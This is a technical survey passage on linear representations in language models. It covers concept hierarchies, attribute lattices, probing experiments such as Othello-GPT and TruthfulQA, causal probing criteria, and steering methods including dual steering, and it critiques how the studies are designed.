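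However, this test supports a more modest conclusion than Park and colleagues drew: it shows that words in the same WordNet category resemble one another. Suppose a false parent is made by merging mammals with tools. If the two categories are equally large and have stable means *a* and *b*, the parent's vector is (*a* + *b*)/2. Subtracting it from *a* gives (*a* − *b*)/2. The dot product of this difference with the parent's vector is (|*a*|² − |*b*|²)/4, which is 0 when the two means have the same length. The difference and the parent's vector would therefore probably stay at right angles after the split, although no hierarchy contains this parent.

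Comparing siblings gives better evidence for real parents. In Gemma, concepts close together in WordNet had similar vectors, and siblings such as mammal and bird had substantial positive cosines, as the shared component for animal predicts. After shuffling, a child still resembled its parent, because the two lists shared words, but siblings became nearly perpendicular. Neither inclusion nor the number of dimensions can produce the similarity between real siblings, and whitening tends to reduce it. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) also found hierarchical structure in Gemma's unembedding vectors, but they argue that it need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

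A test on held-out words most directly answers the critics. Park and colleagues fitted each noun concept on 70% of its words and scored the other 30%. The held-out words scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0. An invented category fails this test for the same reason as *sandwich* in the small example. Its members have nothing in common, so a vector fitted to some of them carries no information about the rest. The simplices of Golechha and colleagues would have had the same problem if the plots had included only held-out words.

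The held-out test also has weaknesses. The WordNet lists include plurals, so a random split can put *dog* in the training set and *dogs* among the held-out words, and their vectors are likely to be similar whatever the category. Shuffling removes this similarity along with the similarity between *dog* and *horse*, so the baseline does not correct for it. Random tokens are also an easy comparison, since a vector could separate common nouns from word fragments without picking out mammals. A test that split the words by stem and compared held-out mammals with birds and reptiles would be harder to pass. Still, unlike the plots, the existing test can distinguish a real category from a meaningless one, which scores 0.

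### Should joy and sadness be opposites?

Golechha and colleagues had another reason to distrust the method. Joy and sadness are opposites, so one might expect their vectors to point in opposite directions, as the male-to-female and female-to-male vectors do. The researchers argued that if whitening makes the joy and sadness vectors perpendicular, it breaks the link between directions and meanings and makes it impossible to steer both ways along a single vector.

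The objection depends on conflating two kinds of concept. Swapping the ends of a contrast from joy to sadness does reverse it, but "is joy" and "is sadness" are separate features, and each distinguishes its own words from the rest of the vocabulary. After "She was overcome with", *joy* and *sadness* both become much more likely than *bicycle*. If the vectors for these two features pointed in opposite directions, anything that raised the score of one would have to lower the score of the other. In the theory, joy and sadness are both children of emotion and share its vector, so the cosine between their vectors should be positive.

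Park also corrected a plot in which the critics had placed words for joy in a plane defined by the vectors for sadness and for all emotions. The plot could not show the angle between joy and sadness because the critics had not estimated a vector for joy. Park estimated both vectors from the critics' own word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them. This is positive, as the theory predicts, and ten times the standard deviation for random directions, although the words on the two lists may also share traits such as frequency or part of speech. The cosine between sadness and the difference sadness − joy was 0.68. It would be 0 under part (a) if joy were a kind of sadness, and 0.71 if the vectors for joy and sadness were unrelated and equal in length.

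One would steer a model toward joy by adding the contrast ℓ(joy) − ℓ(sadness), and toward sadness by subtracting it. Subtracting ℓ(sadness) alone makes sad words less likely relative to all others, and a model could replace them with joyful, neutral or unrelated words. The critics' worry is justified if someone treats a single feature vector as a scale with two ends.

### Concepts as lists of attributes

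Bo Xiong's *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* defines a category by the attributes its members share, rather than as a set of words, the definition used so far. Each attribute, such as *can fly*, has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its score along the direction exceeds the threshold. The points above a threshold form a half-space, and a concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap. If birds fly, have feathers and lay eggs, and eagles also hunt, then the region for eagle lies inside the region for bird.

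A lattice is an ordering in which any two concepts have a meet, the broadest concept that falls under both, and a join, the narrowest concept that covers both. The join of *sparrow* and *robin* might be *songbird*. Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always produce a lattice by turning the scores into a table of which objects have which attributes, then applying a standard result that every such table yields a lattice. Random directions would therefore yield a lattice too, much as random vectors yield a simplex. The hypothesis is informative only if the table and the ordering match facts about the objects.

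To test this, Xiong took between 1,009 and 7,704 objects from each of five parts of WordNet. GPT-4o proposed 60 to 184 attributes for each part and labelled which objects have them, so the answers treated as correct depend partly on another model's output. Xiong represented each object by its final hidden states, averaged over the object's tokens and synonyms. This method allows names with several tokens, such as *German shepherd*, but the object vectors don't come from the unembedding matrix.

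Xiong compared attribute directions from linear discriminant analysis with simple means and random directions. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases that are found.

| Domain | Attributes, discriminant | Attributes, mean | Hierarchy, discriminant | Hierarchy, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
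| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Random directions scored 45% to 50% on attributes and 33% to 50% on the hierarchy, so the attribute scores are well above chance. The attribute scores were similar in Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Among Llama-3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did only slightly better on animals, plants and food but considerably better on events and cognition.

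The results for the hierarchy are less even. Xiong reports that the discriminant method beat the others in every domain, but in Mistral-7B the mean scored higher on plants (60.5% against 57.1%). The formula for deciding whether one concept falls under another may partly explain this. For "an eagle is a bird", it averages the eagle's scores over all attributes and is supposed to give more weight to those that birds have. But Xiong first scales each concept's vector of scores to length 1. With 100 attributes, a typical score is then about 0.1 or −0.1, so the formula gives nearly as much weight to an attribute that birds lack (0.64) as to one they have (0.74).

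The evidence for meets is weaker still. No animal is both a horse and a zebra, so their meet should be empty, but the method's top-ranked terms included *horse*, *pony* and *stallion*. For *dog* and *wolf*, it returned *dog*, *hound* and *puppy*. The scoring rule for meets also conflicts with the definition. Something that falls under both concepts must have the attributes of both, so the rule should take the higher of the two scores on each attribute, but it takes the lower. In a larger test on 200 pairs per domain, each chosen to have a real meet and join, the method still ranked the right answers higher than the baselines did. Its joins were often sensible, such as *predator* and *canine* for *dog* and *wolf*.

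### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) applied some of the lessons from this dispute in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They used hidden states from inner layers so that they could include names of several tokens, such as *Babe Ruth*. For a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they fitted a linear map from the hidden state at *Tokyo* to a later hidden state at *Japan*. They then inverted the map to get a vector for "part of Japan", which should match the hidden states of Japanese cities.

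Sakata and colleagues used a harder split than training on a random 70% of the words. In the test on places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so the maps had to work for parents that were absent from training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method chose the right parent 75% of the time on average across places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. Using the mean vectors of the children gave 40%. A conventional linear classifier reached 55%, but they trained it on some of the test data because it could not otherwise predict unseen parents.

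To test whether the vector merely distinguishes cities from countries, they shuffled the correct answers among parents at the same level. Accuracy, which had been 74% to 84% across four models, fell to under 2%. Like the held-out test on WordNet, this control removes the link between particular words and particular categories and leaves everything else unchanged. It is stricter in one respect, because every wrong answer is a plausible parent of the same kind.

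The design makes the task easier in two ways. Sakata and colleagues kept only examples that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. They also computed the vector for Japan from prompts that named Japanese places, so the vector may contain information about the cities it is used to classify. Even so, the result does not depend on vectors being at right angles, and categories made up at random would not produce it.

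## Probing experiments

The measurement theorem implies that a word-pair vector can serve as a linear probe without fitting. Such a probe cannot have memorized the texts it is tested on, so its successes are easier to interpret than those of a trained probe.

### Word-pair vectors as untrained probes

Park and colleagues tested whether their French-to-Spanish vector, an average over 35 pairs of translated words, could separate French text from Spanish. They took 218 French and 214 Spanish passages of random length from Wikipedia, each ending just before a word from a bilingual dictionary, such as *musique* or *música*. For each passage, they computed the dot product of LLaMA-2's final hidden state with the vector. The theory predicts negative scores for French and positive scores for Spanish, and their histograms show this pattern. The male-to-female vector did not separate the two languages.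 They give no accuracy figures.

The result does not depend on the disputed choice of inner product, because changes of coordinates leave this dot product unchanged. It is also stronger evidence than a trained probe's success on the same passages would be, because a linear probe with thousands of weights can almost always separate 432 passages, whatever their labels.

But the algebra of the output layer makes some success inevitable. For a vector *v* that averages the differences of *n* pairs,

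*h* · *v* = (1/*n*) Σ log [P(Spanish word) / P(French word)],

where the sum runs over the pairs. Up to scale, the score is the average log-odds that the model gives to the Spanish word in each pair. A competent model in the middle of a Spanish passage will prefer Spanish words on average, whether or not the differences are parallel. Suppose the log-odds for three pairs are 6, 2 and −2. The average is 2, so the probe classifies the passage correctly even though one pair points the wrong way. Parallel differences would imply something stronger, that the score also predicts the log-odds of pairs left out of the average, passage by passage. The histograms do not test this.

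Language is also a favourable concept to test. A word-pair vector concerns the next word, while the labels in this experiment describe the passage, and the next word is nearly always in the same language as the passage. For gender, the passage and the next word often don't match. After "The queen opened the", for example, the text is about a woman, but the next word is probably something like *door*. The male-to-female score then compares words such as *actor* and *actress*, neither of which is likely, and the theory does not predict whether the score will reflect the queen's gender.

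### Trained probes and correlated concepts

A trained probe uses whatever helps it predict the labels, including other concepts correlated with them. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is +1 for Spanish and −1 for French, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Another coordinate is exactly +1 for texts about women and −1 for texts about men. In the training sample, half the texts are in each language, 80% of the Spanish texts are about women, and 80% of the French texts are about men. A linear probe trained to predict language by least squares gives a weight of 0.39 to the language coordinate and 0.37 to the gender coordinate. A vector from word pairs that differ only in language would have the direction (1, 0).

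| Test texts | Trained probe | Word-pair probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 88% | 84% |
| Language and gender unrelated | 75% | 84% |

The trained probe outperforms the alternative on texts like those it was trained on, but does worse when gender and language are no longer correlated. Least squares gives gender a nonzero weight only because the language coordinate is noisy.

Park and colleagues' theory fixes the direction in advance, so it does not describe this kind of probe. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a fourth sense of "linear", linear separability, which means that some direction and threshold divide the examples correctly.

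Correlation also makes it hard to say which part of a hidden state holds a concept. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, illustrate this with a language that has only two verb forms, *goes* (70% of the time) and *walk* (30%). Suppose one coordinate encodes whether the verb is singular or plural, and another encodes which verb it is. Deleting the first coordinate removes none of the 0.88 bits of information about number, because the second still identifies the verb, and *go* is always singular and *walk* always plural. Removing all information about number would therefore require deleting the information about which verb it is as well.

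To get around this, Guerner and colleagues split each hidden state into a part inside a candidate subspace and a remainder, then recombine parts and remainders from different texts at random. This breaks the correlation and produces combinations that the model would never compute by itself. They measure information with the model's own next-word probabilities instead of training a classifier, and they set four criteria, each with an ideal score of 1:

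- Erasure: the remainder has no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: the subspace has all the information about the concept.
- Containment: the subspace has no information about anything else.
- Stability: the remainder keeps all the other information.

They applied these criteria to verb number in English, grammatical gender in French, and sentiment in restaurant reviews. The reviews ended with a prompt such as "The food was", so that the next word would reveal the sentiment. They used LEACE, a method for removing linearly readable information, to find a single direction for each concept.

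| Criterion | Number, GPT-2 large | Number, LLaMA-2 | Gender, French GPT-2 | Mean of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

A single direction thus held about half of the information about verb number, and removing it left about a quarter in place. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the rest was stored nonlinearly or whether correlated features had distorted LEACE's result. LEACE does not optimize their criteria, and optimizing them directly would take too much computation. For sentiment, erasure usually looked far worse when they left the correlations in place, so a simple test of what remains after erasure can make a fairly good direction look bad.

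Another approach is to control the examples, as Nguyen and Leng do with their pairs of contrasting prompts. Their reason for scaling the differences in hidden states to length 1 before adding them up is statistical. They assume that the scaled differences *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ scatter around the true direction μ according to the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions. Its density is proportional to exp(κ μ · *x*), where κ measures how tightly the directions cluster. The log-likelihood of the sample is therefore

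κ μ · (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₖ) + constant,

which is highest when μ points along the sum.

The refinement produced directions very similar to the plain mean difference. Measuring length with the covariance of the token vectors also hardly changed them. Nguyen and Leng explain that this covariance stretches all directions by similar amounts in the LLaMA-2 models they examined.

One probing experiment tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, using only six example questions to find a direction for truth. The experiment compared the method with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation.

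| LLaMA-2 Chat | Model's own choice | Direction from PCA | Direction from summed differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 58.2% | 59.7% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

Both directions were much more accurate than the models' own choices, which suggests that the models contain information about truth that they do not use when answering. Some of the margin depends on the scoring method. Under a second method, the models' own choices were right 32.2%, 50.3% and 59.2% of the time, which reduces the gap for the two larger models to 6 and 12 points.

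### What probes find in inner layers

Nguyen and Leng chose the layer that performed best, not necessarily the last. Most probing research does the same. One of the best-known examples uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model to produce legal moves. Its input consisted only of sequences of moves, and they tested whether its hidden states nevertheless contained the board position.

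Researchers trained 64 probes, one for each square of the Othello board, to tell whether the square was black, white or blank. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), these were small two-layer networks, which can compute nonlinear functions. These probes recovered the board accurately while linear probes did poorly, so the representation appeared to be clearly nonlinear.

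Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives the accuracy of linear probes as 62–75% for black and white, and 99% for mine and yours at the fourth layer. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), accuracy with the new labels rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at each of the last three. A linear probe worked even on a single-layer model.

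Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the model plays both colours, so the useful question is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). If *m* is 1 for mine and −1 for yours, and *t* is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then a disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. A hidden state may store both *m* and *t* along directions, but no weighted sum of them gives their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is why the original probes succeeded.

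The linear probes for colour may have learned almost nothing about colour, even though they scored 62–75%. Blank squares are the same under both sets of labels. A game starts with four discs and adds one with each move, so about 47% of squares are blank on average over a full game. A probe that recognized every blank square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%.

According to Lee and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. These results extend the idea beyond word pairs, because latitude and dates are continuous quantities with no natural pair of opposite words. Tigges and colleagues found a linear representation of the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements separate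 most clearly in intermediate layers.

Hernandez and colleagues studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". As Sakata and colleagues describe the method, it approximates what the network computes between the hidden state of the subject, *s*, and the hidden state from which it produces the object, *o*:

*o* ≈ *W* *s* + *b*.

One obtains *W* by measuring how much each coordinate of *o* changes when each coordinate of *s* changes slightly, then averaging the resulting matrices over several examples. The weights come from the model's computation near those examples rather than from fitting a classifier to labels.

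A shared offset between words is the special case in which *W* leaves every vector unchanged. With other matrices, a relation can be linear even when the offsets between its word pairs are not parallel. For example, if *W* rotates vectors by 90 degrees and *b* is zero, it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The offsets, (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), are perpendicular. Low scores on analogy tests therefore do not rule out this broader kind of linearity.

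The approximation worked well for some relations, such as country and capital, and badly for others, such as company and CEO, although the models had learned both kinds of fact. Later work links the difference to how often the two names appear together in training text.

### Features that are not directions

Relations such as company and CEO show only that a linear method failed. In other cases researchers have identified the shape of a representation that is not a single direction. Lee and colleagues collect several:

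| Feature | Shape | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week, months | circle | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Numbers in two-digit addition | spiral | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Elements of the periodic table | spiral | Llama 3 70B |
| Position of a token in a sequence | concentric shells | GRU, a recurrent network |

A linear probe can succeed on concepts arranged in a circle without revealing the circle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, then along Monday's direction Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score less. A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest, and the same holds for every other day. Seven successful probes would therefore be compatible with both a circle and seven independent directions.

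On the circle, the difference vector from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of 0.62 with the one from Tuesday to Wednesday and −0.90 with the one from Thursday to Friday, so "one day later" has no common direction. The seven difference vectors average to zero because they lead back to the starting point. This would be true wherever the seven words were located, on a circle or not, so the word-pair method cannot produce a vector for a complete cycle. It may still work for part of the cycle, such as the change from weekday to weekend.

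Probing can also fail because the probe is too simple. White and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with linear ones. When a linear probe fails, this suggests that the information is hard to read linearly, but it may still be there.

### Presence and use

The opposite error is to credit the model with something the probe itself has learned. A flexible probe with enough examples can memorize which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang therefore introduced control tasks, in which the same probe learns randomly assigned labels. If the probe reaches 95% accuracy on grammatical categories and 93% on random labels, the 95% is little evidence that the hidden states encode grammatical categories. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.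 Lee and colleagues describe how other researchers also measure how complex a probe has to be or how many examples it needs, since two probes with the same accuracy can differ greatly in both.

A trained probe can learn a task itself instead of detecting what the model represents. Control tasks address this problem, and word-pair vectors avoid it because they involve no training. But only an intervention can show that the model uses the information a probe finds. In experiments on an Othello model, Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to change which player owned a disc in the model's internal representation of the board, and the model's moves changed to match.

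Sakata and colleagues ran a reading test and an intervention test on the same vectors. The reading test checks whether a vector such as "part of Japan" identifies the right parent for a place. The intervention subtracts the vector for the true parent from the hidden states and adds the vector for another. It succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. For example, replacing "part of France" with "part of Germany" in the hidden state at *Paris* should make the model give Germany a higher probability than France.

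| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B, reading | Llama 3.2 3B, intervention | Qwen3 14B, reading | Qwen3 14B, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organizations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |

In Qwen3 14B, the vectors identified the right parent for 80% of organisms but changed the model's answer for only 12%. Successful interventions depended on the vectors' direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real vectors succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random vectors of the same length.

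An intervention can fail even when the model uses the information, because the direction that best detects a feature can differ from the direction that changes it, and the model may store the same fact in several places. The results for Qwen3 14B are therefore consistent with either of two explanations. The model may make little use of the information the vectors detect, or it may use that information in a way that intervening along the vectors does not effectively change.

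Transfer between domains points to the same gap. When Sakata and colleagues replaced separate maps for each domain and level with one map for all five domains in Llama 3.1 8B, reading accuracy fell from 75% to 66% and intervention success fell from 56% to 36%. A map trained on one domain could often be used to read another fairly well, but it barely changed the model's answers there. Some features that indicate a thing's category are apparently common to all domains, while the features that affect the output are more specific.

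They also checked whether changing a place's country changes its continent. In one case, they replaced Israel with Morocco for the city of Tiberias. The model then rated Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia, although the intervention had used only the vectors for the two countries. But in cases where all three levels should change, the country changed 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. The continent therefore changed without the country in at least 33% of these cases, so the model was not simply deriving the continent from the new country.

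### The gap between layers

The log-odds formula ties reading to use, but only at the last layer. In earlier layers, many further computations lie between the hidden state and the output. Lee and colleagues show that one piece of the theory survives at any layer. If *h* · *v* measures a feature, then adding α*v* to the hidden state changes the measurement to

(*h* + α*v*) · *v* = *h* · *v* + α|*v*|².

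This implies only that the probe's score will rise. Whether the output also changes depends on how the later layers process the new hidden state.

Yet probes tend to work best in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probing and steering for sentiment peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end, and others in which accuracy for places and dates stopped improving about halfway through the network. A study of six features, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, got its best results at layer 15 of 28. By contrast, the nonlinear representations in Lee and colleagues' collection came most often from the last layer. They know of an explanation for why middle layers make better general-purpose representations, but not of one for why those representations should be more linear.

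Probes and word-pair vectors may detect different things. The last hidden state is used to predict the next token, and many facts about a text have little bearing on that prediction. For example, a film review's sentiment hardly matters if the next word is *the*. The Othello model, by contrast, needs the whole board to predict each move, and in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* its linear probes were still 99.5% accurate in the final layers. This would explain why accuracy declines on some features, but not why others become nonlinear.

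### A more exact hypothesis

The Othello labels and the layer gap both show how much a result depends on what one tests and where. Lee and colleagues' proposal to state the model, layer, feature and texts for each claim comes with a formal definition. Fix a model, a layer, a distribution of texts, a rule that gives each text its correct label, a loss that measures errors, and a tolerance ε. The layer represents the feature linearly if there are weights *W* and a threshold *b* such that

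E[loss(*W* *h* + *b*, correct label)] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left side is one minus the probe's accuracy. With ε set at 0.05, the fourth layer of the Othello model represents mine and yours linearly, but not black and white. A separate clause covers use: a specified intervention on the feature must change the output in the corresponding way.

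The average must cover the whole distribution, not just a sample, so a researcher must test the weights on new texts. Separating correlated concepts under this definition also depends on the choice of texts. If every French text in the distribution is about a man, no measurement on that distribution can distinguish a direction for French from a direction for men.

### Do probes read concepts or answers?

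Even an exact definition assumes that the researcher's label is right. A direction may predict which answers are correct but represent something else that usually accompanies correctness. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that this is usually true of probes for correctness, safety and social bias, and that these probes read the probability the model assigns to an answer.

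A model can express one answer in many ways, for instance by different routes to the same sum. Yu and colleagues call the set of all continuations that give the same answer its basin, and their total probability its mass. They make two predictions:

- Before the model answers, one direction shows how concentrated its probability is. The measure is the sum of the squared masses, which is 0.54 for masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.33 if the three are equal.
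- After an answer, another direction shows how much mass that answer has compared with others to the same question.

For word pairs, the corresponding claim is true by definition because the score at the last layer is an average of the model's own log-odds. Yu and colleagues extended it experimentally to whole answers and to probes trained with labels, using two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma-3 models. For multiple-choice questions, they estimated masses from the logits of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

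The first prediction held moderately well. For pairs of new questions, a linear probe on the hidden state before the answer identified which question had the more concentrated answers 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

To test the second, they trained probes on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, always labelling the correct one as positive. In every training pair, the model favoured the correct answer in one condition and the wrong answer in the other. They used the probes from both conditions to choose answers to the same new questions. As a baseline, they chose the answer whose wording had the highest average log-probability. The probes from the first condition beat this baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and those from the second fell below it in all twelve. If the labels alone had determined what the probes learned, both conditions should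 have given similar results.

To remove correctness from the training data, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable answer as the positive example. The table gives the share of correct choices on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The middle column is for probes trained to rank answers by mass on pairs with large differences, which were not restricted to wrong answers.

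| Model | Baseline | Large differences | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

A probe trained without any correct answers did almost as well as one whose training data could include them. This is probably because these models usually give the correct answer the highest probability, so a probe that finds the most probable answer usually finds the correct one too.

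This suggests another interpretation of the TruthfulQA results, in which the truth direction chose answers better than the model did. The baseline here also did much worse than the probes, because the probability of an answer's exact wording is a poor measure of which answer the model favours. The truth direction may likewise have identified the favoured answer more accurately, without finding any truth that the model represents but doesn't output.

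The experiments do not show that models lack a representation of truth. In the condition where the model favoured the wrong answers, the training set was built from questions that it gets wrong. If the model represents those wrong answers as true, a probe for what it represents as true would reverse in the same way as a probe for answer mass. The two probes would differ only when a model gives high probability to an answer that it represents as false, as it might when prompted to lie. Yu and colleagues also note that most of their tests used fixed lists of answers, because grouping free-form answers by meaning and estimating their probabilities is much harder.

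## Steering experiments

A steering experiment measures the model's output directly, so it avoids the question of what a probe has learned. However, it is hard to decide what the output should look like after steering. If *queen* replaces *king*, the steering vector has worked, but it is less obvious what should happen to *ruler*, *emperor* or *the*. Methods that all replace *king* with *queen* can have very different effects on these other words.

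### From *king* to *queen*

Park and colleagues built a steering vector for each of their 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. They scaled the concept's word-pair vector to length 1 under the causal inner product, then multiplied it by Σ⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors. They multiplied the result by a strength from 0 to 0.4 and added it to the final hidden state. For the test, they asked ChatGPT-4 for texts that should continue with *king*, such as "Arthur was a legendary" and "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the", and used 15 texts for which *king* was LLaMA-2's most probable next token.

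The plots show the log-odds of *queen* against *king* and of *King* against *king* for every text. The intervention theorem predicts that the gender vector raises *queen* against *king* and does not affect capitalization, and the plots match this prediction. The French-to-Spanish vector, which should affect neither gender nor capitalization, left both log-odds roughly unchanged.

The results on 15 texts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the change in log-odds depends only on the unembedding vectors and is therefore the same for every text, as in the experiments on categories. For *queen* against *king*, the change equals the steering strength times the projection of *queen* minus *king* on the concept vector. Park and colleagues plotted the same kind of quantity in their histograms of word pairs. For the histograms, they left each pair out of the average before testing it, but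 for steering they used the full average. If *king* and *queen* are among the 11 male–female pairs, the experiment tests the concept vector on words that were used to compute it.

The capitalization result is also less surprising than it looks. The projections of random word pairs have a standard deviation of 1.41, so a strength of 0.4 changes the log-odds of a typical unrelated pair by about 0.57. This changes the odds by a factor of 1.8, which is small if the odds of *queen* against *king* grow many times over.

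The ranking of the whole vocabulary is more informative, because it does depend on the text. Park and colleagues list the five most probable tokens for three of the texts. The most probable one at each strength was:

| Text | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
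| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

After "Long live the", the top five at the highest strength are *queen*, *Queen*, *lady*, *woman* and *women*. *Queen* ranks above *queen* at strengths of 0 and 0.1 but below it from 0.2 on, so the gender vector changed capitalization in the female pair, which is a small departure from the theory. The plots could not show this because they compare only *King* with *king*.

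In the text about the prince, *em* is the beginning of words such as *emperor*. At a strength of 0.2, *king* has become less likely, but *queen* ranks only fifth, and the top-ranked token has little to do with the change from male to female.

In the text about monarchy, *woman* ranks above *queen* after steering. Park and colleagues correctly point out that the top words still reflect the concept, but "the ruler is usually a woman" differs from "the ruler is usually a king" in more than gender. They also count *her* as a female word, but it was already fourth before steering, and after "usually a" it is more likely to be the start of *hereditary*. The gender vector presumably raised it because the same token is also a pronoun.

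### Log-odds and probabilities

*The Information Geometry of Softmax*, by Park and colleagues, points out that the log-odds between paired words do not determine the words' probabilities. The changes in *em* and *her* are examples of this problem.

The text "He is my" illustrates the problem. Suppose the model gives *father* a probability of 0.6, *mother* 0.1 and *friend* 0.3, and a steering vector adds 2 to the logits of *mother* and *friend*. Since *e*² is 7.39, the three probabilities become proportional to 0.6, 0.74 and 2.22, which gives 0.17, 0.21 and 0.62. The odds of *mother* against *father* have risen from 0.17 to 1.23, as intended, but the most probable continuation is now *friend*. With the same odds but *friend* still at 0.30, *father* would have a probability of 0.31 and *mother* 0.39.

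Park and colleagues call this loss of probability to unrelated words "leakage". It tends to happen when the hidden state moves in a straight line. Suppose a model's next-word probabilities after one text are 0.89 for *Paris*, 0.01 for *Berlin* and 0.10 for *the*, and after another text the cities' probabilities are swapped. The point halfway between the two hidden states has the average of their logits, so each word's probability there is proportional to the geometric mean of its two original values. The result is 0.33 for each city and 0.35 for *the*, up from 0.10 after either text. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, Park and colleagues found that tokens such as *the* and *called* gained probability in this way at the expense of *Paris* and *Berlin*.

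### Dual steering

Park and colleagues call the usual method, which adds a probe β to the hidden state *h*, Euclidean steering. Their remedy, dual steering, starts from the idea that probe weights and hidden states belong to different spaces, a point Yao and colleagues also make.

The expected unembedding vector does belong to the same space as the probe. It is the average of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them:

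φ(*h*) = Σ P(*y*) *u*(*y*).

Park and colleagues call φ(*h*) the dual coordinate of *h*. If the unembedding vectors vary in every direction, each value of φ corresponds to exactly one hidden state, so one can steer by changing φ and then finding the hidden state that produces the new value. Dual steering does this by adding a multiple of β to φ.

A three-word example shows why this helps. Suppose *father* has the vector (0, 0), *mother* (1, 0) and *friend* (1, 1), and β is *mother* minus *father*, or (1, 0). If the words have probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, in that order, the expected vector is (0.4, 0.3). Its second coordinate is the probability of *friend*. Adding a multiple of β to the expected vector doesn't change that coordinate, so all the probability that *mother* gains comes from *father*. The table compares three ways to reach the same odds of *mother* against *father*.

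| Method | Change in *h* | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Add β | (2, 0) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Add Σ⁻¹β | (2, −1) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Dual steering | (2, −1.35) | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

In this example, the earlier method of multiplying by Σ⁻¹ removes most of the leakage but not all of it.

In a real model one cannot simply add a large multiple of β to φ. A weighted average of the unembedding vectors always lies among them, in their convex hull, and a large step could lead outside it, where no hidden state corresponds to φ. Dual steering therefore takes many small steps:

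1. Compute the model's current probabilities and the covariance matrix *C* of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its probability.
2. Solve (*C* + α*I*) *d* = β for the direction *d*, where α is a small positive number and *I* is the identity matrix.
3. Move *h* a short distance along *d*.
4. Repeat until the concept is as probable as desired.

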